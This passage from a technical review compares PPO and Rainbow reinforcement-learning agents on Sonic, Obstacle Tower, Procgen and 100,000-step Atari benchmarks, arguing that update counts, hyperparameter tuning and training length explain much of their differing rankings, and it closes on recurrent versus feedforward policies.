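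If anything, 245,000 updates is too low. Their pseudocode for the pre-trained version of Rainbow draws 256 stored steps for every eight new ones, or 32 per new step, which is four times the published rate. They say this version differs from the ordinary one only in its batch size and in being distributed over many machines. An ordinary agent training at the same rate in batches of 32 would have made one update per step, or 980,000 in all.

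PPO used each step four times, and Rainbow on the published schedule about eight times, as on Atari. Although Rainbow reused its data only twice as much, it made 500 times as many updates, because PPO processed its samples in a few very large batches.

Averaging over 8,192 samples instead of 32 cuts the noise in the gradient by a factor of 16 if the samples are independent, but consecutive moments from one copy of a game are far from independent. Larger batches also don't make the steps longer, because Adam, PPO's usual optimiser, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most in one update, so an agent with 490 updates can't move far from its starting weights.

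PPO's own Atari settings give 12 updates per 1,024 steps, or about 11,700 in a million steps, which is 24 times as many as on Sonic. Nichol and colleagues do not report trying PPO with smaller minibatches, so it is unknown how much of Rainbow's lead smaller ones would have removed. Because PPO made so few updates on Sonic, the 1,260-point gap is weaker evidence about the algorithms than its size suggests.

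### What pre-training changed

Nichol and colleagues then pre-trained both algorithms on the 47 training levels. For PPO they ran 188 copies of the game in parallel, each assigned to one training level, and averaged the gradients so that a single network learned all the levels at once. The network took hundreds of millions of steps to converge, but pre-training beyond about 50 million steps did not improve its performance on the test levels. The pre-trained network then trained on each test level for the usual million steps. Rainbow's pre-training ran on 32 GPUs, each with its own replay buffer and eight copies of the game, and every episode began on a newly drawn level.

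PPO's score more than doubled, from 1,489 to 3,128, while Rainbow's rose by 8%, from 2,749 to 2,969. On the launch page of its *Retro Contest*, a public competition on the benchmark, OpenAI took PPO's gain as a sign that transfer learning "can have a large and reliable effect". Only PPO showed a large effect, however, and Rainbow's gain falls within the error margins.

The new order, with PPO first, is just as uncertain, and the result can fairly be called a tie. The margins of the two pre-trained agents overlap, and PPO is ahead on six test levels and Rainbow on five. PPO's lead comes from one level of Green Hill Zone, where it scored 8,769 and Rainbow scored 6,107. Without that level, pre-trained Rainbow is ahead by 2,655 to 2,564.

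The gap was much clearer on the training levels, where pre-trained PPO averaged 5,084 in its last episodes and pre-trained Rainbow 3,152. Nichol and colleagues give no step count for Rainbow's pre-training, so PPO may have trained for longer. But its advantage of nearly 2,000 points shrank to 159 on new layouts, so a good part of what PPO had learned must have been specific to its training levels.

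### The Retro Contest

OpenAI opened the benchmark to the public from April to June 2018. According to the results page of OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), 923 teams registered and 229 submitted an agent. Teams could see their scores on five test levels during the contest and could tune their agents to them, so OpenAI ran the final evaluation on eleven new levels made by skilled level designers. It tested each of the top ten agents three times per level.

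| Entry | Built on | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Dharmaraja (1st) | Pre-trained PPO | 4,692 |
| mistake (2nd) | Rainbow, without pre-training | 4,446 |
| aborg (3rd) | Pre-trained PPO | 4,430 |
| OpenAI baseline | Pre-trained PPO | 4,070 |
| OpenAI baseline | Pre-trained Rainbow | 3,843 |
| OpenAI baseline | Rainbow, without pre-training | 3,498 |

Dharmaraja, a team of six, gave its agent colour images and a few more button combinations, and rewarded it for reaching screens it had not seen before. Aborg, a single engineer, added training levels from the Sonic games for two other consoles and changed the network. Scores sometimes fell during the first 150,000 steps on a new level, so he also adjusted the learning rate to prevent this.

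The two-person team mistake, which placed second, took OpenAI's Rainbow baseline, changed the number of real rewards in the multi-step return, added a convolutional layer and refreshed the target network more often. These changes raised the score by 948 points, more than the 572-point gap between OpenAI's plain Rainbow and its pre-trained PPO. Pre-training Rainbow hurt performance in the team's tests. The tuned Rainbow finished 16 points ahead of aborg's PPO, even though the Rainbow runs ended early when they hit the 12-hour time limit.

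OpenAI was surprised that some of the best entries were tuned versions of its own baselines, and concluded that hyperparameters matter a great deal, especially for algorithms like Rainbow. The comparison is biased toward the contest entries, because the table shows the best of 229 while OpenAI's baselines were not selected this way. The fresh levels in the final evaluation limit that bias, and the order of the teams did not change much.

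Scores also vary between runs. *OpenAI Retro Contest Analysis*, a contestant's write-up from December 2018, describes two runs of the unmodified Rainbow baseline on the same level. In one, Sonic passed three obstacles smoothly and died at the next. In the other, he got a little further, then ran back to an obstacle he had already cleared and paced in front of it. The contestant tried the PPO baseline only once. In these tests, the untuned JERK script scored higher than both baselines on the contest's public levels, whereas Rainbow had beaten it comfortably in the original paper.

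### Obstacle Tower

*Obstacle Tower* (Juliani, Khalifa et al., 2019) presents a game in which the player climbs a tower floor by floor, against a timer. Each floor is a set of connected rooms with pits, enemies, moving platforms and puzzles, and a program generates the layout, lighting and textures for each new tower. The agent sees the game in 3D from behind its character. Locked doors first appear on floor 5, and the agent must find a key, sometimes several rooms away, and bring it back to open them.

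Obstacle Tower gives 1 point for finishing a floor. Juliani and colleagues found that neither PPO nor Rainbow learned much from this reward alone, so they used a denser version that adds 0.1 for opening a door, solving a puzzle or picking up a key. They took PPO from OpenAI's Baselines and Rainbow from Google's Dopamine library, and left both at the default settings for Atari. The agents trained for 20 million steps, some on one fixed tower and some on 100 different ones. The scores are the average number of floors completed.

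| Trained on | Tested on | PPO | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tower | The same tower | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| One tower | New towers | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 towers | New towers | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| 100 towers | New towers with unfamiliar scenery | 0.6 | 0.8 |

People without special experience of such games averaged about 15 floors on new towers after five minutes of practice. Both algorithms did far worse, and neither averaged even one floor when the scenery was new. In the most important row, with 100 training towers and new test towers, Rainbow completed four times as many floors as PPO. Later papers often quote Rainbow's score in that row as 3.2.

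Juliani and colleagues suggest that Rainbow generalised better because its replay buffer gives it more varied experience. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and PPO's experience was also varied, since it played 50 copies of the game at once while Rainbow played one. The settings may again explain the difference, because PPO made far fewer updates than Rainbow. OpenAI's PPO code collects 128 steps from each copy, then makes four passes over them in four minibatches, for 16 updates per rollout. With 50 copies, a rollout has 6,400 steps, so 20 million steps of play allow 50,000 updates. The 8 copies of the original Atari set-up would have allowed about 310,000, which is still far below the roughly 5 million that Rainbow made.

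Juliani and colleagues used default settings to keep the results comparable with Atari, but running each algorithm with its own library's defaults does not amount to equal treatment. According to the documentation of Google's Dopamine library, changing the settings can shift performance a great deal without indicating any difference between the algorithms. For example, DQN does much better with 1% random actions than with the 10% used in the original paper.

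### PPO-Dash and its ablation

Booth (2019), in *PPO Dash*, set out to learn whether PPO's score of 0.8 reflected a real weakness in generalising. He kept the algorithm and changed nearly everything around it:

- He cut the 54 possible button combinations to eight.
- Instead of four stacked images, the agent saw the current one and the brightness of the one before.
- The agent received the time left and the number of keys directly as numbers, and the images in normalised form.
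- A finished floor paid between 1 and 4 points depending on the time left, a solved puzzle paid 1 point instead of 0.1, and running out of time cost a point.
- Rollouts grew to 512 steps from each of 32 copies, with eight passes over the data.
- A recurrent layer gave the policy a memory.

After 200 million training steps, which took about 140 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card, this agent averaged 10.0 floors on towers it had not trained on. A version without the recurrent layer averaged 9.2. In the first round of the Obstacle Tower Challenge, a competition run by the game's makers on secret towers, the agent also averaged 10.0 floors and came second to an entry that averaged 16.4.

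To find out which changes mattered, Booth reproduced the default PPO and added single changes to it, with three runs of 10 million steps each:

| Version | Average floor |
|---|---|
| Default PPO | 1.21 |
| Eight actions instead of 54 | 4.49 |
| New rollout and learning settings | 1.94 |
| Fewer stacked images | 1.24 |
| Recurrent layer | 1.11 |

Only the smaller action set made a clear difference, and Booth calls the other results inconclusive. PPO's policy starts out nearly even across the actions, and half of the 54 combinations include a jump, so an untrained agent jumps at about half its decisions. In Booth's set, one action in eight is a jump. In his single-run comparisons of action sets, agents with 8, 20 or 27 actions, only one of them a jump, reached about floor 5, while the agent with the full set reached floor 3. An agent that had six actions and could not walk and turn at the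 same time also reached only floor 3.

The agent with a recurrent layer scored slightly below the default in this test, but the best long run used one. These results are compatible because an agent that completes only one floor never meets a locked door and has little to remember. Ten million steps are too few to judge a component that becomes useful on floor 5, and Booth thought a reliable test might take 150 to 200 million.

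Booth's 10.0 against Rainbow's 3.4 reverses the earlier ranking, but it is not a fair comparison of the algorithms. Booth's agent trained for ten times as many steps, with a simpler set of actions, a richer reward and direct access to the clock and the key count. It also played version 1.3 of the game, while Juliani and colleagues had used version 1.0. Nobody had done the same work on Rainbow. Fewer jumps would presumably help any agent that learns by trial and error, and Booth names a "Rainbow-Dash" as a next step. His result does refute the idea that PPO cannot generalise to new towers.

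Booth's PPO agent made 64 updates per 16,384-step rollout for the first 100 million steps, then eight per rollout after he reduced the passes to one. It made about 440,000 updates over the whole run, less than a tenth as many as Rainbow, which played only a tenth as many steps. PPO can climb the tower with far fewer updates than Rainbow, provided that it uses them well and plays enough.

A later study removes some of the doubts about Booth's agent. In *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations*, Pleines, Jitsev and colleagues (2020) trained a feedforward PPO agent with the game's dense reward unchanged. However, they reduced the controls to moving forward, jumping and turning, gave the agent the time left and whether it held a key, and ended each training tower after ten floors. The agent trained on 100 towers in three visual styles. It reached floor 8.7 on average on those towers and floor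 6 on new towers in the same styles. It reached about floor 1 in the two styles it had never seen.

So PPO can beat Rainbow's old score without a richer reward or a memory, though again with much more training and a smaller action set. It was still weak in new scenery, as Juliani and colleagues had found for both algorithms. When Pleines and colleagues watched the agent play, it often wandered through every accessible room until it happened to pick up the key, and ran into the same locked door several times without one. On most attempts in familiar scenery it got stuck on floor 5, where the locked doors begin.

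An earlier version of this agent had placed seventh in the final round of the Challenge. The top four entries all used PPO and added recordings of human play to get past floor 10, where a puzzle with a movable block stops most agents. Alex Nichol, the first author of the Sonic paper, won with an average of 19.4 floors, above the human average. He trained a separate network to recognise objects such as doors and keys, gave the agent a record of its last 50 steps, and replaced the entropy bonus with a term that pulls the agent's policy towards one copied from human players. Agents built on PPO have averaged from 0.8 to 19.4 floors on this game.

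### Procgen

Procgen is a set of 16 small games, including platformers, mazes, shooters and a relative of Ms. Pac-Man. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) designed the games so that a program generates a new level for every episode. When they trained PPO on a fixed sequence of levels, as in Atari games, it learned to play the first several levels of most games competently but did badly when the levels came in random order.

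PPO and Rainbow each trained for 200 million steps on each game, with three seeds and with levels drawn from the full range in both training and testing. Both used the same larger image network, because PPO almost completely failed on these games with the small Atari network. Scores were scaled for each game so that 0 is what an agent can get without seeing the screen and 1 is close to the best possible.

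Rainbow at its default settings, apart from a suitable range of returns, struggled to learn anything beyond trivial behaviour. Cobbe and colleagues suspected the variety of the levels. Rainbow's batch holds 32 stored steps, and when those come from 32 quite different levels, the gradient varies so much from one batch to the next that training becomes unstable. They made two changes:

1. They ran eight copies of the learner in parallel and averaged the gradients. Each update now rested on 256 samples instead of 32, and performance improved greatly.
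2. They made each learner's batch 16 times larger and its updates 16 times rarer, and raised the learning rate fourfold. This saved a lot of computing time and did not lower the scores. They tried neighbouring learning rates and found the new one about right.

These changes take Rainbow far from its published form. Over 200 million steps, the default schedule makes 50 million updates of 32 samples each. Using eight learners reduces this to 6.25 million updates of 256 samples, and the second change reduces it to about 390,000 updates of 4,096 samples. All three versions reuse data at the same rate.

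PPO collected 256 steps from each of 256 copies of the game, or 65,536 steps per rollout, and made three passes over them, each split into eight minibatches. That gives 24 updates per rollout and about 73,000 in total. In the table comparing the three benchmarks, the Obstacle Tower rows assume that the libraries' defaults applied throughout, and the Sonic row for Rainbow assumes the published schedule.

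| Benchmark | Algorithm | Steps of play | Samples per update | Updates | Uses of each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonic | PPO | 1 million | 8,192 | 490 | 4 |
| Sonic | Rainbow | 1 million | 32 | 245,000 | 8 |
| Obstacle Tower | PPO | 20 million | 1,600 | 50,000 | 4 |
| Obstacle Tower | Rainbow | 20 million | 32 | 5 million | 8 |
| Procgen | PPO | 200 million | 8,192 | 73,000 | 3 |
| Procgen | Rainbow, repaired | 200 million | 4,096 | 390,000 | 8 |

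Rainbow clearly beat PPO where it made 500 and 100 times as many updates, but not where it made five times as many. The number of updates probably doesn't decide the outcome by itself, because the default Rainbow on Procgen made by far the most updates of any agent in these comparisons and learned almost nothing. Many small updates help only while a small batch still gives a usable update direction. The benchmarks also differ in many other ways, including how long the agents played.

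After the repairs, PPO performed much more consistently across the 16 games, but Rainbow was significantly better in several of them. Cobbe and colleagues could not explain the instability that kept Rainbow's scores low in others. Small differences on single games mean little with three seeds per game, but Cobbe and colleagues describe Rainbow's successes and failures as large.

Some differences in the set-up favoured PPO. Its discount factor was 0.999 and Rainbow's was 0.99, so a reward 300 steps away kept 74% of its value for PPO and 5% for Rainbow. That could matter a lot in games such as the mazes, where the only reward is at the end. Cobbe and colleagues, whose standard algorithm was PPO, also adjusted the difficulty of the games so that baseline agents would make significant progress in 200 million steps. The benchmark is therefore likely to contain few games on which PPO fails outright.

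On the other hand, the researchers put real effort into Rainbow and did not stop at their first result, in which it barely learned. A year later, *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) took up some of the same questions, examining how a larger batch, a bigger network and a higher learning rate affect Rainbow's speed and scores.

### The 2020 Procgen competition

Later work also improved on PPO's Procgen settings. In *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021) report on a NeurIPS 2020 competition with 545 registered participants. Entries had to learn each game in 8 million steps, 25 times fewer than in the original comparison, and within two hours on one graphics processor. The final evaluation used the 16 public games and four secret ones. One track allowed training on any number of levels, while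 the generalisation track allowed 200 levels per game and tested on new ones.

The organisers' baseline, a copy of Cobbe and colleagues' PPO agent, scored 0.37 on the first track and 0.20 on the second. Microsoft's team MSRL entered unmodified PPO and scored 0.67 and 0.53, placing second for generalisation. The team had used automated searches to tune every PPO setting in the RLlib library, along with the size of the network and a penalty on large weights. It reports that the discount factor, the $\lambda$ of the advantage estimate, the weight penalty and the learning rate mattered most. Its best values were a discount factor of 0.995 and a $\lambda$ of 0.8, compared with 0.999 and 0.95 in the original agent.

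Tuning raised PPO's score by 0.30 on one track and 0.33 on the other. The overall winner, the Toyota Research Institute's team TRI, used Phasic Policy Gradient, the two-phase extension of PPO, and scored 0.77 and 0.61. Its lead over tuned PPO was about 0.1 on each track, a third or less of the gain from tuning. The official scores are each team's best of three trials, which slightly favors unstable agents, but this effect is too small to explain the gains from tuning.

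No plain Rainbow agent finished in the top ten, but some top-ten agents used parts of Rainbow. The runner-up on the first track, with 0.73, trained on stored experience with prioritised sampling. The team Three Thirds used Reactor, an actor-critic algorithm with Rainbow's distributional learning and prioritised replay, and scored 0.69, slightly above tuned PPO. On the generalisation track the team scored 0.37, well below tuned PPO's 0.53. Mohanty and colleagues also report that participants found DQN worked in some games but needed far more play and trained very slowly.

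The rules partly explain this result. On its published schedule, Rainbow would make about 2 million updates in 8 million steps. To finish within two hours, it would have to make nearly 280 updates a second on a much larger network than it was designed for, while also playing the game. PPO can learn from far fewer, larger batches, which a graphics processor handles efficiently. A limit on computing time therefore favours PPO. On Sonic, the limit was one million steps of play, with no comparable limit on computing, and this favoured Rainbow.

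## Why settings tuned for one training length fail at another

Hessel and colleagues chose Rainbow's settings for runs of 50 million steps. Other researchers have since trained it for 20 million steps on Obstacle Tower, one million on Sonic and 100,000 in a widely used Atari test, often with most of those settings unchanged. At 100,000 steps, Rainbow with its published settings plays little better than random on many games, but changing the settings makes it competitive again. Its ranking against PPO also changes with training length in one set of scores on 26 Atari games, where PPO leads on most games after 100,000 steps and Rainbow leads on most after 500,000.

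### How a setting comes to depend on the amount of play

The published Rainbow waits 20,000 steps before it starts learning. That is 0.04% of a full run, but a fifth of a run stopped after 100,000 steps, or just under two hours of play. At its usual update rate, Rainbow would make 20,000 updates in the shorter run, compared with about 12.5 million in a full one.

The obvious remedy is to update more often. Paul and Nema (2023), in *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step*, tried this with DQN on Mountain Car, a small task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They varied the number of updates per step from 1 to 32 and trained 30 agents for 250,000 steps at each value. Average performance settled after about 200,000 steps with one update per step, and after about 50,000 with four or more. Agents at every update rate eventually played well, so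 the extra updates mattered much more early in training than at the end.

The return length and the target-network period together limit how quickly the agent can learn from a distant reward. With three-step returns, a reward at first raises the value estimates only for the three situations just before it. Estimates for earlier situations depend on the frozen target network, so each refresh extends the reward's effect about three steps further back. The published Rainbow refreshes the target network every 8,000 steps, which is about ten times in a run of 100,000 steps. A reward can then affect estimates roughly 30 steps back, or two seconds of play. With 20-step returns and a refresh every 2,000 steps, it can affect estimates nearly 1,000 steps back. These figures are rough, because the network also generalises between similar screens. In a full run the target network refreshes more than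 6,000 times, so the limit hardly matters.

Long returns can speed up learning, but they also add bias. The rewards in the replay buffer followed from the choices of older policies, including their exploratory mistakes, and Rainbow does not correct for this. A 20-step return includes many more of those choices than a three-step return. In a short run, the faster learning can outweigh the bias, but in a long run the bias can lower the final score.

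Exploration schedules have the same problem. On DQN's usual schedule, 91% of moves are still random after 100,000 steps, so the agent rarely acts on its own value estimates. Rainbow's noisy networks avoid a fixed schedule, but some implementations of Rainbow omit them.

### The 100,000-step test

*Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced the 100,000-step test and an algorithm for it, SimPLe (Simulated Policy Learning). SimPLe trains a network to predict the next frame and the reward from four frames and an action. PPO then trains a policy in this simulated game. SimPLe alternates between collecting 6,400 real steps, improving the simulator and training the policy, and uses 102,400 real steps and 15.2 million simulated ones in total.

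On more than half of the 26 games, Rainbow needed at least twice as many real steps as SimPLe to reach the same score, and on Freeway it needed more than ten times as many. PPO did even worse. Kaiser and colleagues had picked games on which either SimPLe or their Rainbow scored above random play after 100,000 steps, so a game on which only PPO made progress would have been excluded.

The Rainbow agent was described as highly tuned. The search covered the return length, the delay before learning, the update frequency, the target-network period and the replay sampling method. For each configuration, five agents were trained on a single game, Pong, for one million steps. The best configuration used three-step returns, a 20,000-step delay, one update every four steps, a target-network refresh every 8,000 steps and prioritised sampling, which are all the published Rainbow values.

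The search was very unlikely to find settings suited to a short run, because it compared agents after ten times as much play as the test allowed. Scores on Pong also change sharply between those two lengths. The chosen Rainbow agent scored −19.5 after 100,000 steps, close to the −20.4 of random play, and 19.9 after 500,000 steps, close to the maximum of 21.

The Rainbow program was also incomplete. It came from Google's Dopamine library, whose version leaves out noisy networks, double Q-learning and the dueling network, according to *Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro, 2020). Kaiser and colleagues used the standard PPO settings from OpenAI's code without tuning them. PPO's original Atari settings allow only about 1,200 updates in 100,000 steps. Inside SimPLe, PPO trained on about 150 times as much play, nearly all of it simulated.

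In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (June 2019), van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides questioned whether the simulator was responsible for the gain. They argued that a perfect simulator that starts only from situations the agent has already visited would reproduce the agent's stored experience, so an imperfect one should not teach the agent more. They retuned Rainbow for 100,000 steps and ran it five times per game. It matched SimPLe's median human-normalised score after 70,000 steps, and its median was about 25% higher at 100,000. They reported beating SimPLe on 17 of the 26 games, although their table of scores shows 16.

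Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, retuned Rainbow differently. Kielak attributed SimPLe's success to the number of updates per real step, which simulated play greatly increases without adding real information about the game. The table shows both sets of changes.

| Setting | Published Rainbow | van Hasselt and colleagues | Kielak |
|---|---|---|---|
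| Updates per step | 1 per 4 steps | 1 | 8 |
| Steps before learning starts | 20,000 | 1,600 | 20,000 |
| Updates in 100,000 steps | 20,000 | 98,400 | 640,000 |
| Return length | 3 | 20 | 3 |
| Target-network refresh | Every 8,000 steps | Every 2,000 steps | Every 500 steps |
| Exploration | Noisy networks | Noisy networks | Random moves, declining over 50,000 steps |
| Learning rate | 0.0000625 | 0.0001 | 0.0000625 |

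The table omits the smaller image network that van Hasselt and colleagues used. They did not test the network or the higher learning rate separately, so either could account for some of their gain. In their tests of update frequency and return length, going back to one update every four steps hurt performance more than shortening the returns. Five-step returns were much worse than 20-step ones, while 10 and 20 steps gave similar results.

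In another experiment, an agent made one update on 128 stored steps after every four steps of play, instead of one update on 32 after each step. Both agents reuse their data equally, but the one with fewer, larger updates scored significantly lower. This fits the suspicion that training on a few very large batches held PPO back on Sonic.

Kaiser and colleagues later raised SimPLe's scores by training the simulator longer. Each retuned Rainbow beats these new scores on 13 games and falls below them on 13. The table gives scores after 100,000 steps on six of the games.

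| Game | PPO, default | Rainbow, tuned on Pong | SimPLe, later version | Rainbow, van Hasselt and colleagues | Rainbow, Kielak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 5.9 | 3.3 | 16.4 | 1.9 | 9.8 |
| Freeway | 8.0 | 0.1 | 16.7 | 27.9 | 25.0 |
| Hero | 569 | 2,676 | 2,657 | 6,857 | 6,458 |
| Kangaroo | 140 | 39 | 51 | 779 | 605 |
| Pong | −20.5 | −19.5 | 12.8 | −19.3 | 1.3 |
| Road Runner | 1,430 | 524 | 5,641 | 9,600 | 2,697 |

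Both retuned Rainbows beat SimPLe on Freeway, which had been SimPLe's showcase game. They also needed far less computation. Kielak's Rainbow finished training on a game within 24 hours on eight processor cores, while SimPLe took more than three weeks. But SimPLe stayed well ahead on Pong and Breakout, so its simulator may still have helped on some games.

### PPO and Rainbow change places

Kaiser and colleagues also printed scores for PPO and Rainbow after 500,000 and one million steps. Counting the games on which each algorithm had the higher average gives this result:

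| Steps of play | PPO ahead | Rainbow ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 18 games | 8 games |
| 500,000 | 4 games | 22 games |
| 1 million | 5 games | 21 games |

All three rows used the same settings. Many margins in the first row are tiny, such as 291.0 against 290.6 on Alien, because neither agent had learned much. Still, a paper could have reported that PPO learns faster than Rainbow if it stopped at 100,000 steps, or the opposite if it stopped at 500,000.

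In the first row, replacing the Rainbow tuned on Pong with the retuned version from van Hasselt and colleagues puts Rainbow ahead of PPO on 22 of the 26 games after 100,000 steps. This comparison draws on two separate papers and is no fairer than the original, because Rainbow now has settings for short training, while none of these papers retuned PPO.

Rainbow's published settings can also be improved for training lengths between the extremes. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow*, a 2021 study of larger batches and networks, reports that a modified agent came close to the original's median score with one-twentieth of the data, about 10 million frames.

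Similar reversals appear outside Atari. *Short-to-Long* (2026) compares a new method with matched baselines in 720 pairs of runs on simulated robots. The new method's average return was 12.7 points lower than the baselines' over the first half of training and 27.0 points higher over the second. *SoK* (2026) reports that PPO agents with a changed learning rate or discount factor were still improving after 2.5 million steps on a simulated cyber-defence task. A longer run might therefore have ranked the settings differently.

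### Do good settings carry over?

Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested this directly with about 108,000 training runs. They used the retuned Rainbow of van Hasselt and colleagues, here with 10-step returns, and DrQ(ε), a version of DQN that makes small random changes to its training images. Both agents were developed for the 100,000-step test. The researchers varied 12 hyperparameters on the 26 games, with five seeds each, and trained for either 100,000 or 10 million steps (40 million frames).

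To measure consistency, they ranked the values of each hyperparameter by final score and let values with overlapping error margins share a rank. They then checked how far each value moved up or down the ranking from one situation to another. For a hyperparameter $H$ with $|H|$ values, the score is

$$\text{THC}(H) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} \frac{\max_k r_k(h) - \min_k r_k(h)}{|H| - 1}$$

where $r_k(h)$ is the rank of value $h$ in situation $k$. A score of 0 means that the ranking never changes. Suppose three batch sizes rank 1, 2, 3 on one game and 3, 2, 1 on another. Two of them move by the maximum of two places and the third stays put, so the score is $(1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67$.

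Good settings mostly carried over between the two agents, with every score below 0.5. They mostly did not carry over between training lengths, and several preferences reversed:

| Setting | After 100,000 steps | After 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Steps between updates | 1 best, 6 poor | 6 much better than 1 |
| Return length | About 10 best | Shorter best, down to 1 for Rainbow |
| Adam's $\epsilon$ | Below 0.00015 best | 0.015 best |
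| Layer normalisation in the dense layers | Worse than none | Best option |
| Image network at a quarter of its usual width | Worst | Best |

Adam's $\epsilon$ is a small constant in the step-size formula, usually there to prevent division by numbers near zero, and few people tune it. The reversal in update frequency matters more for comparisons with PPO, because frequent updates were the main reason the retuned Rainbow succeeded at 100,000 steps. Obando-Ceron and colleagues suggest that the shifting data and targets of reinforcement learning may explain such reversals, but they did not test this.

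The best settings varied by game. In the long runs, a batch size of 4 was best for DrQ(ε) on Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Seaquest and worst on nearly all the other games. A discount factor of 0.99 was best for Rainbow on a dozen games and worst on Private Eye, a hard-exploration game. On Gopher, Rainbow scored about 28 times as high with one-step returns as with 10-step returns.

The scores across games and across training lengths are hard to compare, however, because the formula uses the largest change in rank, which can only grow as situations are added. The score across games covers 26 situations and the one across training lengths covers two, so some of the difference comes from the measure itself. The individual reversals are better evidence, but they concern two related value-based agents, so they do not show which of PPO's settings would need to change.

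### DQN with a different optimiser

An old baseline can also look weak because nobody has updated its settings. The original DQN used the RMSProp optimiser and the Huber loss, which treats small errors like squared error but grows more slowly for large ones. Obando-Ceron and Castro trained DQN on 60 Atari games with each combination of RMSProp or Adam and the Huber loss or squared error, using five runs per game. Adam with squared error did best, clearly outperforming the original pair. With RMSProp, the Huber loss tended to do better, which explains why DQN's designers chose it. A researcher who changed one setting at a time from the original could therefore have kept the Huber loss.

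They also tested DQN on nine smaller tasks, five of them miniature versions of Atari games. With Adam and squared error, DQN sometimes beat the full Rainbow there. They did not show this on full-size Atari, so the result does not overturn Rainbow's large lead over DQN in the original paper. But Rainbow trains with Adam, so the optimiser probably accounts for part of that lead, which readers might credit entirely to Rainbow's six additions.

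Such gaps persist partly because the experiments take so much computing time. Obando-Ceron and Castro estimate that producing the evidence for Rainbow took about 34,200 GPU hours, not counting tuning. Few laboratories can repeat that for every old baseline and training length.

### Castro's argument about mathematics and code

Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, concludes that performance often depends more on an algorithm's settings than on its mathematical properties, citing SimPLe, DQN's optimiser and the consistency study as evidence. Researchers define algorithms in the mathematics of Markov decision processes, in which an agent sees the full state of its world, acts and receives a reward. The programs they run have many settings that the mathematics leaves open, and the benchmarks fit the mathematics only loosely. For example, an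 Atari screen does not show the full state of the game, and agents learn to maximise discounted reward while papers report undiscounted scores.

He also compared DQN with Rainbow on different subsets of the Atari games and found that their ranking could change with the subset. He recommends that researchers explain their choice of training length, tune on one set of games and compare on another, and report results for each game. Above all, he wants the field to focus less on beating scores and more on understanding why agents behave as they do.

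An algorithm's mathematics determines which settings it can use. Rainbow could go from using each step about eight times to using it 32 times, or 256 in Kielak's version, because it can learn from old data. A2C cannot do this, and PPO can do it only to a small extent. Rainbow's recovery at 100,000 steps therefore came partly from its mathematics, although it also required new settings.

Some broad results have also held up across different code and benchmarks. Hessel and colleagues found that combining all of Rainbow's parts gave the best agent overall on Atari, and Obando-Ceron and Castro found the same on their small tasks. A reversal on some subset of games does not show that an average is wrong, since almost any algorithm with a better average loses on some games. The average is still useful to someone who faces an unfamiliar game and lacks the resources to test both algorithms.

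Competition over scores can also correct mistakes. It gave van Hasselt and colleagues a reason to retune someone else's baseline within months. By 2023, the 100,000-step test had led to an agent that exceeded human performance.

These points justify using average scores as a rough guide for choosing an agent. They give much weaker support to the claim that one update rule is better than another, because that comparison requires both algorithms to have settings suited to the length of the run. PPO did not have such settings in the 100,000-step test, so its scores there are weak evidence of how well it could learn from two hours of play.

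## Recurrent and feedforward policies

PPO and Rainbow agents often differ in their networks as well as their settings. The published Rainbow is feedforward, while some PPO agents on hard games, such as those of Burda et al. and Booth, had recurrent policies.

Adding memory to an algorithm has given mixed results. Across Atari games, memory raised A3C's score on about twice as many games as it hurt, but the median score hardly changed. On Montezuma's Revenge, a recurrent PPO agent did worse than a feedforward one at one discount factor and better at another.

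### What four images show and hide

The agent receives one image per environment step, so a stack of four covers about a quarter of a second of play. Two images show which way a ball is moving and how fast, and a third shows whether it is speeding up. The stack contains no information about earlier events unless their effects are still visible on the screen.

In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) could not identify any game, among the 49 Atari games on which DeepMind had tested DQN, where four frames lacked information the player needed. One of those games is Montezuma's Revenge, whose screen does not show the history of keys and doors. The omission is understandable because hidden state matters only once an agent plays well enough to encounter it. DQN could not reliably leave the first room, and an agent that stays there has no spent keys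 to remember.

Suppose two rooms look identical, but a reward of 10 lies to the left in one and to the right in the other. If the agent enters both equally often, a feedforward network learns that each direction is worth 5, and the agent finds the reward half the time at best. An agent that remembered which corridor it came through could find the reward every time.

### How a network learns to remember

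The usual memory is an LSTM (long short-term memory) layer between the image network and the outputs. It holds a list of numbers, the recurrent state, and rewrites the list at every step. Irie, Gopalakrishnan and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Exploring the Promise and Limits of Real-Time Recurrent Learning*, use a simplified LSTM with this update:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + (1 - f_t) \odot z_t$$

Here $c_t$ is the recurrent state after step $t$, $z_t$ is new content computed from the current input and the old state, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gate $f_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets what fraction of each old entry remains. After 100 steps, an entry keeps 37% of its value if the gate stays at 0.99, but less than 0.003% if it stays at 0.9.

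A recurrent network has to learn what to store, and the benefit of storing something may come many steps later. Backpropagation through time handles this by treating the steps as layers of one deep network and passing the gradient back from each step to the one before. The computer must keep the activations of every step until the backward pass reaches them, so longer sequences need more memory. In one of Irie and colleagues' set-ups, training used about 1 GB plus 0.038 GB per step, or 4.8 GB for 100 steps and 39 GB for 1,000.

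Researchers train recurrent policies with truncated backpropagation through time, which cuts the sequence into segments and stops the gradient at each boundary. The recurrent state still passes from one segment to the next. Suppose the segments are 128 steps long, and the agent picks up a key at step 20 and reaches a door at step 200. The state at the door may still contain information about the key, and the policy can learn to use it. But the gradient from step 200 goes back only to step 129, so it cannot train the network to store that information at step 20.

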